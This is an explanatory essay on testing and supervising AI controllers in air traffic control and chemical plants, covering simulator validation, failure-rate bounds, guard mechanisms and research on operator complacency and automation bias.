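### What a human exam takes for granted

An exam for people tests only what people might get wrong, so it can miss errors that an automated agent might make. Examiners don't check whether a trainee would notice a frozen radar picture, because any trainee would notice that 15 aircraft had stopped moving, but an agent might keep instructing those aircraft to turn. Examiners also don't need to repeat an exercise with one aircraft two miles further west. A person who handled the first version would almost certainly handle the second, but a program might have a rule that changes its behaviour at exactly that distance.

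Some of the objectives fit machines oddly for the same reason. One that remains in scope is that the candidate "maintains focus despite varying traffic levels", which is hard for a tired trainee, but a program doesn't get tired. Another is that the candidate takes responsibility for its own performance and finds and corrects its own errors. An instructor can ask a human trainee what went wrong and judge from the answer whether they have understood, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence from Hawk.

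The exam is useful for assessing people partly because a training college can see how trainees who passed performed afterwards, and adjust the exam if it let weak ones through. There is no such record linking an agent's grades to its later performance. Even for a person, passing the basic course only gives access to more advanced training, so an agent with the same grades has at most shown that it is ready for harder tests. Carvell and colleagues mention that language models have taken the US medical licensing and bar exams, where there is the same gap between answering the questions and doing the job.

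Instructors watch the agent work and can object to anything that looks wrong, including faults that no score covers, as they did with Hawk and Falcon. This makes the exam much better than a purely numerical test, but instructors can only judge what happens in the exercises. They will not see how the agent handles a frozen radar picture unless someone stages one. The runs are also short, so an agent that made a dangerous error once every ten hours on average would have an 86% chance of working for 90 minutes without one.

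Machine Basic Training is therefore worth keeping as one test among several. Testers could add trials aimed at machines, such as freezing the data feed, giving two aircraft the same callsign, or rerunning an exercise 100 times with slightly different starting positions. They should also check whether an agent recognises a situation outside its training and asks for help. Assessing how well a controller could supervise the agent requires testing them together.

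### Checking the simulator itself

A good grade in an inaccurate simulator would mean little, so the project tests the twin against two sources of data.

For the training exercises, the researchers tested whether the twin reproduces the college's own simulator. They took logs of human trainees, gave the twin the same instructions at the same times, and compared the aircraft's positions. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, below which an error was unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three final exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft were within these limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. Mean errors were about a quarter of a mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. The limits are fairly loose, since two aircraft that each stray by 2.5 miles in opposite directions change the gap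 between them by 5 miles, which is the minimum separation. However, errors that large were rare.

Real airspace is harder to reproduce. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's most likely prediction with a week of flights by descending Boeing 737-800s. The average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, against 23.0 for BADA, and the error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. The week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues report that the training data came from July to September 2019, so the comparison may include flights the model was trained on.

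The spread of the digital twin's random flights is as important as its best guess. Keane and colleagues used held-out flights to compare how long simulated and real 737s took to finish a descent. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed between the two groups by at most about 16 percentage points. The researchers set no pass mark because no accepted threshold exists.

The team organises its evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a general claim to the evidence for it. The argument starts with the data, then covers the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and finally the agents, and each step depends on the one before. For example, the records sometimes list the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". This would make a simulated aircraft descend too early, and the team could mistake the labelling error for a fault in the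 flight-path model. The team therefore uses radar data to find when the aircraft actually began to descend, and corrects the label.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They also leave open whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately, since the two might interact in unexpected ways. Uses away from live traffic need less assurance. NATS (2026) reports, for example, that a platform based on the twin helped to assess human applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

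### Mallard, an agent that tests its own plans

Mallard, a newer rules-based agent, is an example of the problem of separating agent from simulator. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is designed to simulate every manoeuvre in the digital twin before giving an instruction. It works in airspace with fixed lanes, so it chooses lanes, heights and speeds instead of steering aircraft in any direction.

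Mallard first plans the most efficient route for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. If two aircraft would come too close, it tries a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both to a parallel lane or sending one lower, and simulates the whole sector again in case the remedy creates a new conflict. It searches sequences of up to three changes. If nothing works, it sends both aircraft to free heights and alerts a person, which the researchers count as a failure.

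The simulated radio failure addresses the fault for which instructors failed Hawk, because a plan has to remain safe without further instructions. But if Mallard's exam also uses the same twin, an error in the twin can hide a bad plan from both Mallard and the exam. For example, if the simulated 737s descend faster than real ones, Mallard will judge an unsafe crossing safe, and the exam will confirm it. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that modelling errors would carry through to the agent's decisions. A fair test would use a different simulator, or change the aircraft's behaviour without giving Mallard the changed model. So far, controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic in walkthroughs, and it has run a small subset of the exercises but not the full exam.

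### The live-data trial

Project Bluebird planned to finish with a "shadow trial" in 2026, in which agents would work on live traffic data without controlling any aircraft. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, described this plan to IBTimes UK, and Aerospace America also reported it. Early in 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream and was still developing the means to use it. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page mentions no completed trial, and there appears to be no public report of one.

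The trial would test how the system handles conditions that are missing from tests on stored data. Live data can arrive late or with gaps, the twin would have to use weather forecasts instead of the corrected records available afterwards, and nobody would have chosen the traffic in advance. Keane and colleagues say the system would need to raise a warning if the data became too old, and to alert the agents when conditions moved outside the range in which its predictions can be trusted.

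A shadow trial has the same limitation as a recording, because real aircraft would follow the human controller's instructions and not the agent's. The twin can get around this by simulating the aircraft in the agent's sector while surrounding traffic follows the live data, but real pilots would still never hear an instruction from the agent.

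## Introducing the system to live control in stages

After a shadow trial, in which an AI system's decisions don't reach the process, plants usually limit the risk of live control by handing over authority gradually. The handover at the Yokkaichi butadiene tower followed a clear order. Its controller learned by reinforcement in a simulator rather than by copying operators. Nearly all the public evidence about it comes from the tower's owner, ENEOS Materials (JSR until April 2022), and the vendor, Yokogawa.

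### From the simulator to the valves

The project started in August 2020 with a search for a suitable task. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa users' conference that the company wanted a process that still needed frequent operator actions, with a clear aim, useful data and a worthwhile gain in stability, quality and energy use. It did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had already tried and failed to automate the tower's two valves with simpler methods, the DCS and APC.

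Yokogawa then built a simulator of the tower and trained the controller on it with FKDPP, a learning algorithm from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president. In so few trials, the controller is unlikely to encounter a rare combination of faults unless engineers stage one.

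In the engineering review that came next, engineers ran the controller on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. According to Yokogawa's 2022 announcement, they repeated this on real-time data and also checked whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training.

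For the following six months, the controller worked in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the setting into the DCS themselves. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, this would come to about 17,500 recommendations. Each rejection during such a period serves as a failure report, because a person has caught a doubtful decision before it moved a valve. The most useful information would be how many recommendations the operators rejected, why, and whether the number fell, but the companies have not published it.

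Operators of any advisory system can correct an error before it leads to others, so only closed-loop control would fully test long sequences of the controller's own decisions.

That stage began on 17 January 2022. Rules limited what the controller could do, and the existing alarms and interlocks, along with an off switch, provided further protection. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

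Operators were still uneasy, and during the first weeks several phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of reviewing its recommendations had evidently not prepared them for everything it would do. The calls also point to a weakness in the off switch, since an operator who phones for permission loses time, and in a bad upset that delay might matter. The test may have added to the hesitation, because the project needed at least 30 days entirely under AI control to count as a success. A plant running such a trial should tell operators in advance that they may stop the system without asking, and should not treat a stop as a failed trial.

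### What the companies report

The controller ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It stopped on 21 February because the plant was due for annual maintenance.

The system resumed operation after the shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced its formal adoption. According to Yokogawa (2023), over the year it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura has since said that the system has run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

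The 40% reduction is relative to the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use. The companies do not describe a comparison under matched conditions. If more waste heat was available in the second year, steam use would have fallen under manual control too. A plant could check this by alternating between AI and manual control every few days for a couple of months and comparing days with similar weather, feed and waste heat.

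A large saving is still plausible. Staff say that the controller operates both valves at once, which a person cannot do, and keeps the level within 5% of its target. An operator who adjusts by hand every 15 minutes may well keep a margin of extra steam for safety. Staff also say that people can learn from the controller when it moves the valves in ways no operator would have tried.

### What running without a failure proves

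Four years without a problem sounds like strong evidence of safety. How strong it is can be worked out if the controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Then

chance of no failure in *n* hours = e^(−λ*n*)

The chance of running for *n* hours without a failure drops to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, where λ is the true failure rate per hour. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

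| Running time without a failure | Hours | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 35-day test | 840 | 1 in 280 hours |
| One continuous year | 8,766 | 1 in about 2,900 hours |
| Four continuous years | 35,064 | 1 in about 11,700 hours |
| About 34 continuous years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

After the 35-day test, the record was still compatible with a failure about every 12 days. The four-year figure is too generous because the tower did not run during shutdowns. If maintenance took one month a year, the bound would be one failure in about 10,700 hours.

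The last row corresponds to a requirement in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level. At the lowest level, a function that works continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To show this from operation alone, a plant would need about 300,000 hours without a failure. One failure would raise the total to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Ten towers could accumulate 300,000 hours in under three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same controller in similar conditions.

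The upper bound of 1 in 11,700 is a limit on the controller's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The controller may be much safer, but the record is not enough to establish that.

Even this modest result depends on constant conditions. The 35-day test took place in winter, so it did not cover summer heat. The controller may also have changed. According to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the same model remained in use after the 2022 shutdown, but the company reports in its customer account that a new version with higher stability started that April. Both could be true if the revision was small, but if it was substantial, a different controller ran the first 840 hours. Any later retraining would raise the same question, and staff have said they are working on a new model.

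A learned controller fails when it meets a situation it handles wrongly, rather than wearing out at random as a relay does, so another thousand quiet nights add little evidence that it is safe. Suppose it mishandles one combination of storm and pump outage that occurs on average once in ten years. The chance of going four years without seeing that combination is about 67%.

The arithmetic also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the controller chose a bad setting and a change in the weather happened to bring the level back, the failure would go unrecorded. Someone also has to judge whether a problem was "model-related" or caused by a faulty sensor. During the advisory period, even if operators found nothing unsafe in 17,500 recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as one unsafe recommendation in about 5,800, or one every two months. That bound also assumes that they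 would have recognised every unsafe recommendation.

For these reasons, the controller may not serve as the tower's safety barrier. Engineers can rate a conventional interlock by analysing its simple design, using the known failure rates of its parts and testing it regularly. The learned controller's operating record is good, but it falls short of what even the lowest rating requires by a factor of more than eight.

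The combination can still be safe. Suppose the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 11,700 hours, the worst rate that the four-year record allows, and an independent interlock fails to act once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. Then

1/11,700 × 1/100 = 1 dangerous event in 1.17 million hours

Most of the safety in this example comes from the interlock. Sakura made the same point about the design, saying that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, which they would not if one faulty level sensor gave both a wrong reading.

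Bye (2026), who has no stake in tower control, reached a similar conclusion for nuclear plants in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. He writes from the Halden project, a research programme in Norway under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. He suggests limiting a learned controller's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its exact intended use, and basing the safety claim on traditional back-up systems. He does not specify what criteria would show that a system is confined in this way.

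Confining the controller is easier at Yokkaichi, where it moves two valves, than on a larger unit. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) describes an AI system at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS Corporation, a separate company in the same group as ENEOS Materials. The system uses 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves at once on a butadiene extraction unit. The developers say it has run continuously since January 2023, after a two-day trial announced in December 2021 and repeated tests, and that it is more economical and efficient than manual operation. Testing every combination of ten values for each of three inputs takes 1,000 cases. With ten inputs it takes ten billion, and with 363 no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

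### Limits, monitors and fallback controllers

Interlocks are a last resort, and a trip can mean a lost day of production. Engineers can add a guard to a learned controller to deal with many errors before they trip an interlock. The guard usually combines limits on the controller's output, a monitor for unfamiliar conditions and a simple fallback controller.

*Output limits* are the easiest part to build. The DCS keeps the controller's setting within a fixed range and limits how far it can move from the last one. Suppose the tower's valve may move between 30% and 60% open, by at most two points every 15 minutes. If the valve is at 40% and the controller outputs 90%, the valve moves only to 42%. Reaching the 60% limit would take ten steps, or two and a half hours, which gives an operator time to notice.

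Limits cannot catch a wrong setting inside the permitted range. If the valve should be at 35% and the controller holds it at 55% all night, no limit stops it. Separate limits on two valves can also miss a harmful combination, such as both valves being near the top of their ranges when either alone would be harmless. Tighter limits catch more errors but delay the correction when the process needs a large, fast one. At two points per step, a correct move of 16 points takes two hours.

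*A monitor for unfamiliar conditions* compares the current readings with those used to train and test the controller. The simplest version checks each reading against its usual range, so it misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neighbouring temperature sensors each read between 70 and 80 °C and almost always agree within a degree. Readings of 71 and 79 °C are both normal separately, but the controller has probably not been trained or tested on them together. A better monitor also models how the readings vary together and measures how far the current readings are from the usual pattern. When the distance passes a threshold, the monitor alerts the operator or hands control to the fallback.

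If the monitor's threshold is set to flag one in 100 ordinary situations, the tower gets about one false alarm a day, and operators may stop taking the alarms seriously. Setting it to flag only one in 10,000 reduces false alarms to about one every 100 days, but the monitor then misses more situations that really are unfamiliar.

Even a well-tuned monitor cannot detect when the controller is wrong in familiar conditions. It also misses changes that no sensor records, such as a sticking valve, and may miss a sensor that drifts slowly through plausible values. If the controller was trained in a simulator, a situation may be thoroughly familiar from training even though the simulator modelled it badly. Yokogawa defines its AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent". The definition does not specify that extent, which is a good reason to have a monitor.

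*The fallback controller* takes over when the monitor raises an alarm, the AI system stops responding or an operator switches the AI system off. It should be simple enough for engineers to predict its behaviour. It might be a PID loop that holds the level with plenty of steam, without trying to save waste heat. Keeping the tower safe for an hour is much easier than running it efficiently for a year, so a method that could not do the AI system's whole job may still make a good fallback.

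The DCS needs to check that the AI system is still calculating new settings, and switch to the fallback if it isn't, because a frozen computer that keeps sending the same number looks just like steady control. The switch also has to happen early enough for the PID loop to recover the tower. If the loop can do this from any level up to 60%, and the level can rise by three points between checks, the switch must happen by 57%. If the level sensor is faulty, switching to a fallback that relies on the same sensor will not help.

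At Yokkaichi, the fallback is for an operator to set these two valves by hand, a skill that operators now practise less.

### Section by section at Fadhili

Yokogawa used the same algorithm at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents there control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the natural gas, while too much wastes energy.

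The early steps resembled those at Yokkaichi. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, they also used it to test how the agents handled disturbances and behaved near their operating limits. They later connected the agents to the existing control system and left its interlocks in place.

The tower's controller gained authority over the same two valves in steps, whereas the Fadhili project extended AI control to one section of the unit after another, in three phases. Extending control by section limits how much of the plant a bad agent can disturb at first. But each new agent changes the conditions for those already running. If one agent cuts the steam supply to save energy, another may receive amine solution that still holds more acid gas than it did when operators ran the unit. Hours without a failure in the first phase are therefore weaker evidence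 of reliability once the second begins, and engineers need to test the agents together as well as one at a time.

Yokogawa (2025) reported 10% to 15% less use of amine and steam, around 5% less power, better stability and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, which it did not quantify. These initial results come from the vendor, as do the tower's figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The savings are smaller than the tower's 40%, but they are not directly comparable, because the tower's figure covers only the steam used to maintain one liquid level, while these cover a whole process.

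Yokogawa has since made AI control easier to buy. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the latest version of its CENTUM control system includes AI functions as standard and went on sale on 19 November 2026. A plant that already has the software will spend less to start, but it still needs its own simulator, review and advisory period. At Yokkaichi, it took 18 months to reach the end of the 35-day test.

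### Waste incinerators in Japan

Incinerators, like Uniper's waste-fired boiler, burn fuel that keeps changing. Wet food waste burns slowly while dry plastic burns fast and hot, so operators watch the flames to judge how combustion is about to change. Most plants already have automatic combustion control, which uses conventional methods to adjust air and feed, so the AI system takes over the corrections that operators still make.

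The engineering company Hitachi Zosen tested such a system at the incineration plant in Mito between 2021 and 2022. It uses images of the fire from the last several tens of minutes to predict what the fire will look like next. The control system uses this prediction along with its sensor readings. Hitachi Zosen reported that poor combustion became much less frequent, that manual operations fell by 86.4%, and that the incinerator ran stably for about 73 days under the combined control.

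The 73 days and the tower's 35 measure different things. Nobody took over during the tower's 35 days, whereas "stable" describes the fire, so the 73 days could include some on which operators made corrections. If combustion stayed stable for all 73 days, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one loss of stable combustion in 584 hours, or about one every 24 days. That rate may be acceptable for a fault that operators can correct, but not for one that releases toxic gas.

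JFE Engineering went further in July 2020, when it put BRA-ING on the market as a fully automated system for operating incinerators. Kojima and Suzuki (2021), in *Automated Incinerator Operation Technology for Waste to Energy Plants*, report that plants using it can keep combustion stable without operators monitoring or adjusting the fire. The commercial reason, they explain, is that companies that build incinerators in Japan now often operate them too, under contracts of about 20 years, and want to do so with fewer people. JFE is introducing the system at plants it runs itself, so it bears some of the cost if the system works badly, but it also benefits from reporting good results.

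### What the remaining interventions measure

In the Mito and Fadhili results, fewer manual interventions count as a sign of success. An intervention is any unplanned change a person makes to a setting or mode that the system was controlling. Plants should exclude planned changes, such as a switch to another product, and report interventions per 1,000 hours of running so that a shutdown does not look like an improvement.

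An 86.4% reduction in manual operations leaves 136 for every 1,000 performed before. Each remaining intervention shows only that a person decided to act, not that the system failed.

| | Operator intervenes | Operator does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs help | Counted, and useful | Not counted, and possibly dangerous |
| The system does not need help | Counted, but unnecessary | Not counted, normal running |

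The count is the sum of the left-hand column and a reasonable measure of how much manual work remains. It can mislead as a measure of safety, because it falls both when the system improves and when operators stop noticing its errors. It also rises when operators distrust a good system, as it might have at Yokkaichi if the nervous operators had pressed the switch instead of phoning.

The remaining interventions are also likely to be harder than the ones that disappeared. Suppose that 50 of the original 1,000 operations dealt with difficult upsets that called for real skill, and the rest were routine. If the system removed only routine work, those 50 would make up 37% of the 136 that remain, up from 5%. A plant should therefore sort interventions by cause and difficulty before it decides how many operators it can do without.

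To find the missed cases, engineers can replay a random sample of shifts for experienced operators and ask where they would have stepped in. At a plant where nobody monitors the fire, as JFE intends, the number of interventions may be close to zero for that reason alone. The plant therefore needs measures that do not depend on a person's attention, such as the hours outside its emission limits and the number of interlock trips. The DCS can also record every setting that hits one of the guard's output limits and every switch to the fallback controller.

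## Why operators miss the errors of a system that is usually right

An operator who supervises an AI system protects the process only by catching the system's errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system errs in 2% of its decisions. If the supervisor misses 5% of those errors, 0.1% of all decisions are wrong and uncorrected (2% × 5%). If the supervisor misses 60%, that share rises to 1.2%. The butadiene tower needs about 35,000 valve settings a year, so these rates would leave 35 and 420 errors uncorrected, respectively.

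A more accurate system can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose engineers halve the error rate from 2% to 1%, and the supervisor, who now sees fewer errors, goes from missing 5% of them to missing 60%. Uncorrected errors then rise from 0.1% to 0.6% of decisions. To return to 0.1% with this supervisor, the system would have to err only once in 600 decisions.

Psychologists have studied three reasons why supervisors miss errors: complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness. Much of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers rather than operators.

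### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

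In each ten-minute block, the pointers on four gauges drifted off centre 16 times. Usually the automation detected the drift, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed a drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told all participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

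The automation's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. It averaged about 72% for each half of the participants.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block and then diverged. After the fourth block, people with varying automation were catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while people with constant automation caught far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automation down. The people who were used to constant automation improved but did not catch up.

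The team's explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising it if every later encounter is the same. Automation that stayed constant gave people no reason to revise their view.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Control room operators face competing tasks most of the time, since they often look after several units at once.

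The experiment is a weaker guide to how often a plant's operators would miss an error. Its automation failed to detect between one fault in eight and almost half of them, and no plant would keep such a system. Participants also had only ten minutes' practice. A good controller may go months between serious errors, which is closer to the constant condition than to the varying one. But two hours of simulated flying is too short to measure how well people detect something so rare.

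### Automation bias

Automation bias also affects people who have the right evidence in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help (Aviation Today, 2000).

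The researchers looked for two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the computer fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. In a *commission error*, the computer recommends a wrong action and the person carries it out. The students who relied on the instruments alone did better, and Aviation Today reported that their response rates were far higher than those of students who had the computer.

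Aided students missed many problems that unaided students noticed with the same instruments. The difficulty of the task therefore can't explain the misses, and the aid must have changed how students used the instruments. The result does not show that the aid would do more harm than good overall, because that depends on how often the aid is wrong.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. When describing their decisions afterwards, some pilots "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. Similarly, a tower operator who followed bad advice may sincerely tell an investigator that they saw a matching reading on a second gauge, so the investigator needs the log and ideally a record of where the operator looked.

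Experience does not seem to protect people reliably from a system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025 and describes research on automation bias in modern AI-supported work as still limited. The high-stakes fields it names are healthcare, law and public administration, where a person typically decides one case at a time. Results from these fields need retesting in control rooms, where each decision affects the next.

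AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes one of the largest recent experiments, also from healthcare. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

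Participants told emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The measure is the gap between the ratings for the two kinds of patient, so it can fall by more than 100%. If participants without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 96% fall leaves a gap of about a tenth of a point, which hardly distinguishes the patients. A 120% fall reverses the gap, so participants worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

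Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the results to lack of effort or to a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

An average would hide most of this. If the predictions were at their best for nine patients in ten, with a gain of 60%, and at their worst for the tenth, with a loss of 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges), the average result would still be a 43% improvement. The researchers therefore recommend testing people and AI together and reporting separately on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They developed the test method they recommend, so they have a stake in it, but the argument doesn't depend on their figures. A larger concern is that students made up more than 97% of the participants. The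 researchers say that, in other studies, years of experience did not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes, but a dozen nurses are too few to test that here.

### Loss of situation awareness

An operator may notice a failure promptly but handle it badly because they have lost track of the process. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, and then making the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

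The study concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. This supports Bainbridge's point that operators who are not controlling a process lack an up-to-date picture of its state. Watching more closely may therefore not be enough, since an operator can follow every move a controller makes without working out where the level is heading.

Short spells of automation may be less harmful. In another experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 young adults did three simulated flight tasks, handed one of them to a computer for ten minutes, then took it back, and repeated this cycle four times. They noticed only 25% to 50% of the small lapses built into the automation, depending on the task. Even so, their performance did not drop significantly when they returned to manual control. Each task had only six participants, so the experiment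 could easily have missed a moderate loss, and the researchers left open what would happen after longer spells. A tower controller may run for weeks between manual adjustments.

### When checking less is reasonable

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling operators "complacent" blames them for dividing their attention rationally. Nobody can watch every gauge all the time, and someone who has seen no failure in a thousand checks has reason to check less often and spend the time on something else. Even an operator with the best possible checking schedule would miss some failures, so Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than that schedule required.

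A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose each check costs *c* in lost attention to other work, the system fails λ times per hour, and each hour of undetected failure costs *L*. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*)

Suppose an hour of undetected failure costs 50 times as much as a check (another invented figure). With one failure every 100 hours, the best interval between checks is 2 hours. With one failure every 10,000 hours, it is 20 hours. The operator of the more reliable system is right to check a tenth as often, and each failure then lasts 10 hours on average instead of one. Total harm still falls because failures are so rare. Over 10,000 hours, the plant has 10 hours of undetected failure instead of 100. But when a failure does occur,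 the long delay in noticing it will look like inattention by the operator.

The model also shows where reasonable checking can go wrong. The operator has to guess λ, and a good record is weaker evidence than it feels. By the 3/*n* rule, a thousand checks without a failure are still compatible with one failure in about 330 checks. Failures also cluster in storms, after maintenance and during start-ups, so a schedule based on the average rate would check too rarely at those times. The operator and the plant may also be trying to minimise different losses, because checking puts the operator behind on other units today, while the plant would bear most of the losses from an accident that may never happen.

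The objection does not fully explain the 1993 experiment. Participants had been told to concentrate on other tasks, which does make infrequent checking reasonable. But a rational checker should look more often when the automation misses seven faults in ten minutes than when it misses two, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between people at these two levels of constant reliability. This is weak evidence, because there were only about six people at each level. Stronger evidence comes from the people whose automation varied in reliability. They caught many more faults and did not steer or manage fuel any worse, so the others could apparently have checked more with little harm to their other tasks. Neither result shows where anyone was looking, since the researchers measured only detections and did not track eye movements.

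Whichever reading is right, telling operators to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much, because it reduces neither their other work nor the effort of checking. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the results, and an employer cannot order people to feel accountable. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. The term implies that the person trusted the machine too much, so organisations respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

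Changing the task is more promising. Since people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, a plant can reassign an operator's other units when a storm arrives or the controller enters unfamiliar conditions. It can also tie checks to such events instead of fixed times, and make checking easier, for example by putting the second level gauge next to the first. In the model above, cutting the effort of a check to a quarter halves the best interval between checks, so the operator has a reason to look more often without being asked.

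### Supervising a copy of the operators

A system that imitates operators may also share its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor working alone would misjudge 5% of situations. If the system's errors fall in unrelated situations, and the supervisor works out each decision independently, the supervisor misses only 5% of those errors, which gives the 0.1% of decisions in the opening example. But the system learns from the records of this supervisor and their colleagues, so it tends to go wrong where they do. If the supervisor would also make 60% of the system's errors, then 1.2% of decisions are wrong and go uncorrected, even though the supervisor checked every one with full attention. Neither complacency nor automation bias is involved, so more vigilance would not help.

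On the tower, for instance, every shift may have learned to cut the steam too early after rain. The clone copies this error. A supervisor who works out the setting independently gets the same wrong answer and takes the agreement as confirmation.

Other errors come from the cloning itself. A clone that has learned to repeat the last setting will leave the valve alone when an operator would have moved it. The supervisor would not have made this mistake but may still miss it, because operators usually leave the valve alone and the clone's inaction looks normal. Supervisors of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that unsettled the operators at Yokkaichi, are more likely to notice an odd decision, but they have less basis for telling a mistake from an improvement.

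This argument rests on how the systems learn, and it still needs an experiment that compares supervisors of a clone with supervisors of a different kind of system. The nursing study suggests that having different weaknesses is not enough protection, because the system's answer can influence the supervisor's judgement. According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily without it, but when participants saw its misleading predictions, they got these cases wrong too.

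Before a plant relies on supervisors to catch the clone's errors, it can estimate how many of those errors they would make themselves. Engineers would collect simulated situations in which the clone's decisions turned out badly, then ask supervisors what they would have done, without showing them the clone's answers. If supervisors repeat a large share of the errors, the plant needs a check that does not come from its operators, such as a calculation of how much liquid is entering and leaving the tower, or a process engineer who reviews settings against their results.

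### The crash in Tempe

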